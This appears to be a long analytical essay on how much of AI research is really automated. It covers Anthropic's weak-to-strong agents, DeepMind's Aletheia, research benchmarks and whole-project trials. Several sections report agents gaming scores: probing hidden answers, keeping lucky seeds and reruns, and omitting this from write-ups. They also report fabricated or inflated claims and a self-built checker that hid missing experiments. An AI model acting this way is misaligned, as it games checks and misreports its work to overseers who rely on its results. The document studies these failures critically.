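In April 2026, Anthropic reported that nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 had beaten human researchers on an open problem in AI safety. The problem is how to train a strong model when the only teacher available is a weaker one, much as people might one day have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the "performance gap recovered":

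gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is what the strong student reaches when it trains on correct answers. A result of 0 means that the student does no better than its weak teacher, and a result of 1 means that it reaches the best possible score.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents proposed the ideas, ran the experiments and shared their findings on a forum, and they recovered 97% in five days at a cost of about $18,000. The effort was unequal, since the agents worked for 800 hours in total and two people have at most 336 hours in a week. Still, the difference in results is very large, and the agents made a real contribution to closing the gap.

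People contributed more to the result in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) than the headline suggests. They chose the problem, and the paper explains that they deliberately picked one unusually well suited to automation, with a single objective measure of success. They also built the datasets, the scoring server and the tools for training models. The agents received the code for the human baselines too, so some of the human work they outperformed had helped them.

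People also gave each agent a different starting direction, such as using tools for examining a model's internals or reweighting the training data. These hints were vague, but Anthropic took the unusual step of measuring their effect by running a second team without them. Those agents soon converged on similar ideas and recovered a little under 69% of the gap, almost three times as much as the humans had. A few sentences of human direction thus appear to account for more than a quarter of the gap, though a comparison between two teams gives only a rough estimate. Human input could also hurt, as the agents did worse when people prescribed a fixed sequence of steps.

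The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. Some worked out hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Others trained with many random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance elements of training) and kept whichever did best, which is the same selection effect with an agent choosing. People patched the test environment and disqualified the entries they caught. When Anthropic described the study again in June, it acknowledged that people had chosen the problem and the scoring, but concluded that "Direction-setting was the only meaningful role a human played." That gives the agents too much credit, because the research also depended on people to catch false successes.

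The methods had mixed success elsewhere. The best one recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, while another worked on mathematics but made coding worse. When the team tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, the gain was half a point, within the range of chance. Anthropic describes this in its summary as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 78% of the gap, well short of the best. They suspect the gain was small because of how they applied the method. The trial therefore doesn't rule out transfer to production models, but the 97% was measured only on two small models, with a metric that people built for them.

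In an August 2026 follow-up, Anthropic had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks of failures such as deception and sycophancy. There too, people had already devised ways to score these failures.

### Aletheia and the Erdős problems

Google DeepMind's Aletheia is among the best documented of these systems, and the documents show how much human work can go into a result called "autonomous". The agent drafts a proof, then revises it until it passes the agent's own checker or the attempts run out. In December 2025 its developers ran it on all 700 problems then marked "open" in a public database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened to the answers.

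Aletheia's checker cut the 700 attempts to 212 possible solutions. Mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of these and found 137 fundamentally wrong. Another 50 were technically correct but answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask, often a trivial one. Nine of the remaining 13 were for problems that already had a solution in the literature. Aletheia had found five of those solutions there and had produced its own for the other four problems. Only four solutions seemed to be new, and none would make a research paper by itself.

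*From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that 13 out of 700, or about 2%, is not a valid success rate, because the 13 include solutions that the agent only looked up and nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open. The 700 figure is still useful, because without it readers would know about four solutions but not the other attempts.

The mathematicians decided which answers counted as solutions, though they did not find the central arguments themselves. They spent the most time checking whether a solution was already known and whether it answered the intended question. The number of new solutions fell from nine to four as they found earlier work. They also rewrote the proofs and corrected small errors. For one problem, five mathematicians couldn't agree whether the original proof was rigorous enough, so the team published the output of a later run instead. The team described all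 of this in the paper and promised to publish the unedited outputs as well.

Summaries of AI results can leave out human contributions. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that Aletheia "autonomously solved four open Erdős problems in a study of 700". This is accurate about the proofs, but it omits that mathematicians had picked those four out of 212 candidates.

Aletheia did better under a stricter procedure. In February 2026, academics with no connection to AI companies released FirstProof, a set of ten problems from their own research. The DeepMind team pasted in the problem statements unchanged, fixed the instructions for extracting answers in advance, and ran two versions of the agent. Most of the experts consulted judged that one version had solved four problems and the other five. By taking the better answer to each problem, the team could report six.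 The team also published both sets of results, so readers can see how much choosing between the two raised the score. OpenAI submitted solutions too, but Feng and colleagues note that OpenAI admitted using human guidance and did not disclose what that guidance was.

They propose two remedies. The first is a pair of scales, one for the importance of a result and one for the AI's share in it. The levels of the second scale are primarily human, collaborative and "essentially autonomous". Work can qualify for the top level without being fully automated, because people may still pose the question and correct minor slips. The other remedy is a "human-AI interaction card", a short table listing who contributed what, in order. They recommend publishing at least the most important prompts and raw outputs with it.

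Their card for a paper on eigenweights, a set of constants in number theory, is useful, but it needs a line for failed attempts. Aletheia produced all the mathematics, and the card lists just three human entries, each asking the agent to handle another family of cases. The project began because an earlier model had solved a related problem on an internal test, and the agents had made no progress on most of the other problems in that effort. Feng and colleagues report this elsewhere in their paper.

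### The dispute over a CRISPR-like discovery

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Its layout resembles that of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted to edit genes. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), the company said Claude found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists", and that human scientists did all the laboratory work.

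Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that the discovery was not new. His team had studied the same enzymes for four years, and Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports his claim that he described the pattern first, in unpublished doctoral work. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the team had also shared its research with Claude. Anthropic answered that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists had no access to them. Mestre did not accuse the company of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the announcement suggested, according to Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026).

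Mestre would have priority even if Claude had rediscovered the enzymes alone, so establishing who was first doesn't establish who did the work. Anthropic's reply, if correct, rules out the most alarming explanation, that the Copenhagen team's conversations leaked into the result. It doesn't address Mestre's own explanation, because "high-level direction" could mean "look for something interesting in viral DNA" or "look for unusual arrangements around this family of enzymes", and the second instruction would contain much of the discovery.

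The agents' original instructions would reveal much about how far people guided the search. So would a list of the other searches Anthropic ran and the other patterns the agents flagged, along with the name of whoever judged this one worth announcing. Without those records, readers can't check either side's account, and the announcement is weak evidence that AI can choose its own discoveries.

### What a complete disclosure would contain

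A complete disclosure would follow the research run from beginning to end and include the parts that led nowhere.

| Step | What to disclose |
|---|---|
| Problem | Who chose it, what else they considered, and what they already knew about AI's chances |
| Metric | Every version, with the date of each change and the reason for it |
| Starting material | A copy of all the code, data and notes that the AI received |
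| Prompts | The full text, including standing instructions and earlier drafts |
| Interventions | A dated log of every correction, repair and new instruction |
| Runs | How many people started, stopped early and discarded, including trials with earlier prompts |
| Selection | The number of candidates at each stage, who or what chose among them, and by what rule |
| Editing and checking | The raw output beside the published version, and the result of every check |
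| Outside work | Any data, advice or research that people supplied after the run began |

The disclosure should also include the hours people worked and their expertise, because ten minutes from a leading specialist can matter more than a week of reformatting. Where practical, a second run without a contribution, like the one Anthropic did without its starting directions, gives the best evidence of how much that contribution mattered.

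A team that registers its runs, metric and selection rule before the runs start can't leave out the failed ones unnoticed. A company that wants to protect its methods could publish the counts and give the full record to an independent examiner.

Each entry should distinguish "none" from "not recorded". A team has evidence of automation if it logged human interventions throughout and found none. Readers will also take a blank entry to mean "none", even though a team that kept no log could honestly leave it blank.

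## What AI research benchmarks show and what they leave out

Benchmarks are good evidence of capability. They leave less room for doubt than a single impressive result because every model gets the same material, works without help, and has its failures counted in its score. But the people who build a benchmark choose the problems, prepare the starting material and decide what counts as success, which someone still has to do in real research.

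### How the tests work

*CORE-Bench* (2024) tests whether an agent can reproduce published results, using 270 tasks drawn from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. At the hardest level, the agent gets a paper's code, data and introductory notes, but no instructions for running the code. It has to install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the output.

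OpenAI's PaperBench is harder because the agent gets the paper but not the code. It has to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, and a language model grades the result against a detailed checklist that the papers' authors helped write. At the launch in April 2025, the best agent scored 21%. On three of the papers, people with doctoral training in machine learning scored 41% after 48 hours.

MLE-bench, also from OpenAI, tests agents on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. The agent trains a model and submits predictions, and a program scores them against answers the agent can't see. The main score is the share of competitions in which the agent would have won at least a bronze medal against the original human entrants.

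METR's RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended engineering problems, such as making a piece of code run faster. METR had 61 experts try them for eight hours at a time and compared their scores with those of AI agents. Which group did better depended on how much time both had. With two hours each, the best agents of late 2024 scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents.

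In PostTrainBench, an agent takes a small model that has only been pretrained and trains it further to improve its score on one benchmark. The human baseline is the finished version released by the model's developer. According to Clark, the best agents averaged 25% to 28% in April 2026, while the developers' versions averaged 51%. The comparison is uneven in both directions because the developers had large expert teams but were building a model for general use, while the agent could focus on a single test.

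Anthropic gives each of its new models some code that trains a small language model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The score is how many times faster the code runs than the original. Anthropic warns that the score depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so a high score doesn't mean that real models can be trained faster.

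METR's time horizon combines results from many tasks. METR finds out how long each task takes skilled people, then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures. The chance of success on a task that takes people time *t* is

P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *h* is the time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Task length is the time a person would need, and the model may finish much sooner. Anthropic's summary describes the horizon as the time a model "could work", which is a common misreading.

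| Measure | Early score | Later score | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench, hardest level | 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) | None |
| MLE-bench | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) | Medal thresholds from human entrants |
| Anthropic's training-speed task | 2.9 times faster (May 2025) | 52 times faster (April 2026) | 4 times faster after 4 to 8 hours |
| METR's time horizon | 4 minutes (March 2024) | At least 16 hours (April 2026) | Built into the measure |

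METR said that the 16-hour figure, for Claude Mythos Preview, was near the upper limit of what its tasks could measure. As models outgrew the older tests, researchers built new ones. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how well models plan experiments. The model under test proposes each experiment and interprets the outcome, while a separate AI agent, the same one for every contestant, writes and runs the code. The eight tasks are secret and range from selecting training data to defending a model against hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn also had 24 human experts work with the same coding agent, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the baseline. Their main measure is

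compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs to reach a score / computing time the model needs to reach it

Claude Opus 5.5 achieved a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it typically matched the experts with less than half the experimental computing time. Its average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. AI can now beat good researchers at planning small experiments toward a goal someone else has set.

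### What a high score can hide

All of these tests supply a clear goal and an automatic score. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, the blogger frmsaul (2026) calls such problems "number-go-up tasks" and points out that even if they were automated, people would still have to decide which numbers are worth raising.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much models depend on seeing a score. On four of their tasks, they withheld the scoring method and the data for checking progress, and told the model only that its work would be scored. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts in the comparison had seen their own scores, so 0.54 probably understates how the model compares with them. Still, most research resembles the version without a score. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*,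 tried six models on actual work at Epoch AI, including the two that top Epoch's own index of benchmark results, and none met the standard for an employee.

A model's training data may also contain the answers to a test. Chan and colleagues note that some tests draw on public material from GitHub, Kaggle or published papers, which can end up in training data. MLE-bench is especially exposed because Kaggle winners often publish their methods.

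Even without leaked answers, an agent may find a way to avoid the intended work. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines agents' logs from the hardest level of CORE-Bench, which has 45 test tasks. It reports 20 tasks with shortcuts, such as copying a result from an existing file instead of running the code, and 15 errors, including wrong answers in the key and unsolvable tasks. Most of these flaws became apparent only once agents were good enough to run into them.

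The benchmark's flaws don't account for the high scores. The best agent scored 100% on a corrected set of 39 tasks, and two agents scored 100% on 19 tasks drawn mostly from fields new to the benchmark, such as physics and engineering. Agents' ability to rerun published code seems to be real and fairly general.

Once scores approach 100%, a test can't show how much better the next model is. A model with a perfect score may also still fail sometimes. Nadgir and colleagues calculate that a model that succeeds 39 times out of 39 could have a true success rate as low as 91%.

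Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. In the same study, GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the tasks with one scaffold and 51.3% with a second. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 100% with the second scaffold and 82.1% with a third. Comparing the two models with only one scaffold could therefore give a very wrong idea of the gap between them.

Scaffolds can also distort trends. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) recorded 26.7% for GPT-5 on the hardest level of CORE-Bench. Nadgir and colleagues got 84.6% from GPT-5 with a different scaffold and the corrected tasks. The corrections probably account for some of the difference, but part of an apparent year of progress in models may come from improvements in the software around them. If people built that software and adjusted it after each failure, they contributed to the score.

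Some stages of research have hardly any tests. Toner and colleagues divide the work into four levels: engineering, running experiments, forming ideas, and strategy and leadership. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the last two. TasteVal now covers part of forming ideas, but it gives the model the problem to work on. It also limits each run to 40 hours on one chip, so it can't show whether AI would know when to commit months of compute to a frontier model. Trials of whole projects, such as the InnovationEval that Owen (2026) describes in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, cover more of the stages together.

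The lack of tests for higher-level research tasks makes full automation hard to anticipate. Toner and colleagues warn that there may be little data on those tasks until shortly before AI can do all of them.

No one has shown that models can supply new ideas in these tests. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system compare 540 of the models' final submissions with the existing literature, and none contained a newly invented component. None of the human experts' submissions did either. Like the models, the experts combined and adapted known methods in their 40 hours of computing time, so the test may be too short to call for invention.

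### Fifty steps in a row

Research involves long chains of steps, and small error rates add up. Suppose a project has 50 steps, each of which depends on the one before, and AI gets each step right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole project succeeds is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

or 36%. To succeed nine times out of ten, the AI would have to get about 99.8% of the steps right. A benchmark score of 98% looks close to perfect, yet on this calculation most projects would fail.

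Agents can notice and repair their own mistakes. If an agent makes errors in 2% of steps but repairs nine in ten before they do any harm, only 0.2% of steps leave lasting damage, and its chance of success over 50 steps rises to 0.998⁵⁰, or about 90%.

METR's formula gives a rough way to check this reply. A model with a 12-hour time horizon and 80% success on 70-minute tasks would be close to the best models of early 2026, according to figures from Clark and Chan et al. For such a model, the formula predicts success on about 93% of ten-minute tasks and 55% of 500-minute tasks. If a 500-minute task were just fifty ten-minute tasks in a row, with independent errors, the model would complete only about 2% of them. Multiplying the success rates of short tasks can therefore badly understate how often agents succeed on long ones.

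Self-repair is probably part of the reason. Errors also cluster. A model that interprets a problem correctly may get nearly every step right, but a wrong interpretation will lead to failure however small the steps are, and extra attempts won't help because they only correct for random slips.

Repair also requires the agent to detect the error, which is harder for a false conclusion than for a crash, because a false conclusion produces no error message and looks much like a true one. Nadgir and colleagues had five agents state their confidence after each task. The agents succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%, and their confidence distinguished successes from failures no better than guessing. The newest of the five used GPT-5.4, so later models may judge their own results more accurately.

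TasteVal reports a similar weakness. The strongest human experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. An agent that works this way can build on a lucky result, and no error message will reveal the mistake. The 36% figure is therefore probably far too pessimistic for engineering, where errors tend to show, and less so for deciding which findings to believe.

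### Testing research judgement

Research judgement is difficult to score because there is often no answer key, so Anthropic assessed it in hindsight. It picked out 129 moments from its researchers' sessions with Claude between January and March 2026 when the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and had them propose the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, won 64%.

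This doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. Anthropic itself points out that it deliberately chose moments when they had gone wrong. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. Suppose detours make up a share *d* of all decisions, and these two figures hold for the rest of the researchers' work. Claude would then win

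0.64*d* + 0.20(1 − *d*)

of the comparisons. It would win more than half only if *d* were above 0.68, so researchers would have to go astray in more than two-thirds of their decisions. If they did so in a tenth of them, Claude would win about 24%.

Another weakness is that the judge, a Claude model, might prefer the kind of suggestion that Claude models make, although the low score on the researchers' strong moves suggests that any such bias is limited. The judge also knew how the researcher's choice had turned out, whereas nobody had tried Claude's. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number alone, because the models were tested on the same moments with the same kind of judge.

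*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were strongly confident and the scores were at least two points apart. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would choose it 77% of the time.

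Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did no better, scoring near the 50% expected from guessing, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents.

With only 92 pairs, luck can change the scores a great deal. Random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 barely stands out from chance, and the benchmark can't reliably rank one model above another. The human figure of 83% agreement is also uncertain, because it comes from only the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* also objected that the researchers seemed to spend only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable 5 did little reasoning and had no web search, so both may have performed below their best.

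The next-step comparison and TASTE can give such different impressions because their designers selected cases differently. Anthropic kept moments when a person had chosen badly, which makes it easier for a model to beat people. Baig and colleagues kept pairs on which people were confident and clearly preferred one proposal, which gives people the advantage. Mythos Preview's 64% and Fable 5's 60% therefore don't measure the same ability.

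The decisions also differ in how much evidence is available. In a debugging session, the logs often contain clues to the right next step, and the rest of the session soon shows whether a direction was good. The value of a research proposal may stay unclear for years, so TASTE has to use researchers' opinions as its answer key. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them.

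*IdeaTaste* (2026) has the same limitation and acknowledges it. It compares ideas from AI agents with papers that researchers later published, so a good idea that nobody pursued counts as a miss. But in a blind comparison, experts found the AI ideas that matched no later paper less feasible and less likely to succeed than human papers that the AI had failed to anticipate, so the misses can't all be overlooked good ideas.

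So far, AI's judgement looks strongest on questions that an experiment can quickly settle, as in TasteVal. The evidence is weaker for other questions, partly because the models do worse on them and partly because nobody has a good way to score the answers.

### Clark's argument from the combined trend

Clark accepts that every benchmark has flaws, and bases the case for automated AI research on their combined trend. This is a good response to objections about flaws that affect only one test. For example, leaked Kaggle solutions can't explain why Claude makes training code run faster, and errors in CORE-Bench's answer key can't explain a longer time horizon. So many scores would be unlikely to rise so far in two years if AI had not become much better at engineering.

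Nearly all of the tests Clark relies on have a clear goal and a score that is quick to compute. Combining them doesn't remove this shared flaw, so the overall trend would look much the same if AI had improved only at work of that kind. TASTE lacks such a score, and almost none of the models tested on it clearly beat guessing, although its 92 pairs are too few to rule out modest skill.

A combined score can also hide where a model is weak, and for full automation the weakest necessary skill matters more than the average. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch AI's overall index but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

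Clark also points out that low scores on a new benchmark have tended to become high ones within months, as happened with CORE-Bench. Today's weak results on research judgement may well not last, but a forecast that AI will acquire a skill is not evidence that it already has it.

The combined trend therefore supports the claim that AI systems can do a large and growing part of the engineering in AI research. It can't establish that they did all of the research behind any particular model, because a benchmark score doesn't show who did the work at the company.

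## Trials in which AI carries out a whole research project

Benchmarks test AI on parts of a research project that people have prepared for it. In a trial of a whole project, an agent gets a research problem and some compute, and has to find an idea, test it, decide whether it worked and write up the result. Several groups ran such trials in 2026. Their agents handled the engineering well but were much worse at judging whether they had found anything.

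### InnovationEval

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an agent can invent something as useful as a method that human researchers recently published. The method is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Owen reported the first results in October 2026. The agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to develop a new post-training technique that beat a strong existing baseline. The SDPO paper was not in either model's training data, and the agents had no internet access to look it up. Each agent could use 3,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour's use of one AI chip.

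Epoch AI compared each agent's improvement with SDPO's:

share of the gain = (agent's score − baseline score) / (SDPO's score − baseline score)

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the gain. But its method made training much slower, and other methods could have used the extra time too. At similar training times, and counting only the part of its method within the task's scope, Sol achieved 15% of the gain. Even this seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

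GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out before Epoch AI had finished its write-up. The SDPO paper was probably in their training data, so their runs tested whether a model already trained on the answer could get the method to work. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO. It never mentioned the method, though it had searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 began to build SDPO but stopped after several experiments went badly. Epoch AI also ran Fable 5 again and gave it the text of the paper. None of these runs matched the published result.

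Owen concludes that AI has trouble both having ideas and carrying them out. The trouble carrying them out is surprising given AI's high scores on engineering benchmarks. The weakness may be more in interpreting the first results than in writing the code. Fable 5.1, for example, abandoned a method known to work instead of looking for a fault in its own version.

The trial's only target, SDPO, is demanding because it is an idea that succeeded. Researchers also spend months on ideas that fail, and those rarely become papers. If nine out of ten comparable human projects gained nothing and the tenth produced SDPO, the average human project would achieve 10% of SDPO's gain, which is less than Sol's 15%. The real average is unknown because no human team attempted the task with the same code and compute. The agents fell well short of a good published paper, but they may have done at least as well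 as a typical researcher would with 3,000 GPU-hours.

A single paper also covers only one kind of work, so an agent that fails at post-training might still do well at another kind, such as filtering data. Once new models have trained on the paper, Epoch AI will need a different one, and it plans to repeat the exercise. Owen thinks the models tested score far better than models from a year earlier would have, so the 15% may soon be out of date.

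### Papers graded by the people who asked the question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a method they call shadow evaluation. They took the central question of a paper that its authors had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. An agent worked on the question without seeing the paper, and one of the original authors then reviewed the result as if for the conference.

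They preferred these reviewers to ordinary peer review because peer review is inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers in 2014 and 2021, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Someone who has spent months on a question can also judge an answer to it in more depth than a reviewer who has only a few hours.

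The team ran two such trials, both with Claude Opus 4.8. One question was how to describe and control the personas a chatbot can adopt. The other was how to detect when the data fed to a model that makes predictions from tables has drifted from what the model was built for. The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set the budgets. Each agent had five days, later extended to six, $3,000 for the model's own work, separate credit for experiments, and full web access.

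| Criterion | Personas paper | Data-drift paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, called its experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". The traits it studied seemed hand-picked, and one of its measures looked circular. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the other paper, objected to its central inference. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen also thought the paper added nothing to two earlier ones. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which alone would have disqualified them.

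The reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and noted that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault themselves. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

The problem was how the agents responded to disappointing results. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tested and rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, mostly on small or artificial data, and then spent the remaining days documenting its negative result. Both agents had an AI reviewer that read each draft. It never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that Africa and Nguyen later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing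 their claims, but neither started again. Fable 5.1 backed away from SDPO early, which looks like the same weakness, and in that case the idea clearly deserved more patience.

People intervened by repairing a bug in the scaffold, extending the deadline by a day, and asking for a more readable rewrite. These interventions supplied no ideas and should have helped the agents, so they don't weaken the negative result. If the papers had been good, the interventions would have mattered a great deal in judging whether the research was fully automated.

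Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They released the reviews and logs so that others could check their interpretation, but withheld the detailed logs for the paper that was still private.

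The original authors also had months to work, while the agents had days. But the agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, and the reviewers objected far more to the choice of experiments than to their number. When the team repeated the data-drift trial with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, that agent spent the whole budget in just over two days and still made no new contribution. Kapoor told Nature that full automation of open-ended research is a long way off. But 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of the report, also includes another expert's view that stricter guardrails in the software would prevent some of the failures.

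According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic had deliberately limited what Fable 5 could do in frontier AI research. If those limits also applied in InnovationEval, Anthropic's own staff could get more from the model than its failure there suggests.

### Trials with newer models

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., October 2026) reports a larger trial that included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers and wrote down what each would have to achieve to succeed. Nine agents attempted all 15, with no time limit. The subjects were computational, from quantum computing to plasma physics, so the trial covers the process of research more than AI research itself.

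To pass, a submission had to be honest, complete and up to the scientist's standard. None of the 135 submissions passed, and 114 failed on honesty. The most common faults were a paper that didn't match its code (90 submissions), numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence (85) and claims of work the agent had never done (68).

All 135 submissions failed, but some agents did better than others. A single missed item was enough to fail a submission, and 128 lacked a required file or record, such as a dated plan. Only 83 missed the scientific targets. If 90% of the items in a category is enough to pass, GPT-6 Astra meets the scientists' success conditions on 4 of the 15 problems, and Opus 4.8, the model in the shadow evaluations, meets them on none. Astra also passed the strict honesty test 11 times, compared with 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for Fable 5. So newer models seem to be better at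 carrying out research projects, and more honest. However, GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, and may have been lenient with work like its own.

The scientists had supplied the direction in every case. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a smaller trial from the same month, AI chose the question as well. Two AI models reviewed the five resulting papers and put most of them at about the level of a workshop, and none clearly at that of a main conference. They rated the papers high for correctness and low for novelty, and in 19 of 20 reviews they thought the main answer was partly predictable from the study's design. These judgments fit the human reviewers' complaints elsewhere, but AI reviews are weak evidence. *VeriLoop* (2026) cites an audit of AI-written papers in which 21.2% of the claims were fabricated and AI reviewers missed 86.2% of the fabrications.

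### Why an agent's own report is not enough

Both original agents in InnovationEval reported inflated results. When their methods failed to help, they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the ones that happened to score well. The transcripts show that both models recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model from different points in its training). Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

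Keeping only the luckiest run, like picking the best of a hundred papers, can make a useless technique look like a discovery, even if the write-up reports that run's result accurately.

Owen is unsure whether the agents were cheating, confused or incoherent. The distinction matters little to anyone relying on the result, because people had to check every submission either way. Both write-ups also described at length techniques that had almost no effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on.

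Agents can also give misleading reports without any sign that they know it. In one of the trials by Lee and colleagues, Fable 5 planned to test four families of methods at two settings, but the program that launched the experiments included them at only one. Fable 5 then wrote a second program to check that all the experiments had finished, but built it from the launcher's list instead of the original plan. The checker counted 41 of 41 runs as complete, although four planned experiments had never started. Each later review relied on the same checker.

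Agents don't always misreport. In the shadow evaluations, they dropped their more attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The helper agents misstated results five times, and the main agent, which was told to check their work, caught all five. Behavior may have differed in InnovationEval because it required a higher score, whereas a paper can report a failure. A misleading report may read the same as an honest one, so the evidence has to come from the code and the logs.

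### The Chain-of-Evidence audit

In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) at Google Cloud tried to make such checking systematic. Their Chain-of-Evidence principle requires every claim in a paper to lead back through recorded steps to a source, such as a log entry or a published article. They audited 60 papers by four existing AI research systems and 15 by their own system, also called ScientistOne. All five systems ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and made three attempts at each of the same five problems in computer engineering, such as cutting the cost of moving data between clouds.

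The audit has four checks:

- **Scores.** The auditors run the submitted program again with the official scoring software and compare the result with the paper. The two must agree to within 1%, or within three standard deviations of the scorer's own random variation if that is larger.
- **Rules.** Several language models read the program and vote on whether it breaks the rules of the task, for example by exploiting the scoring software.
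- **References.** A program searches academic databases for every work that the paper cites.
- **Method.** Language models compare the method in the paper with the code and vote on whether they describe the same algorithm. Leaving out details is acceptable.

| System | Scores confirmed | Papers that broke the rules | References that don't exist | Method matches code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
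| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

The first check covers 12 papers per system because scores on one of the five problems depended on the hardware. Across the four existing systems, it confirmed 30 of 48 scores, and about 8% of the references did not exist. Only 25 of the 60 papers described the method that their code used.

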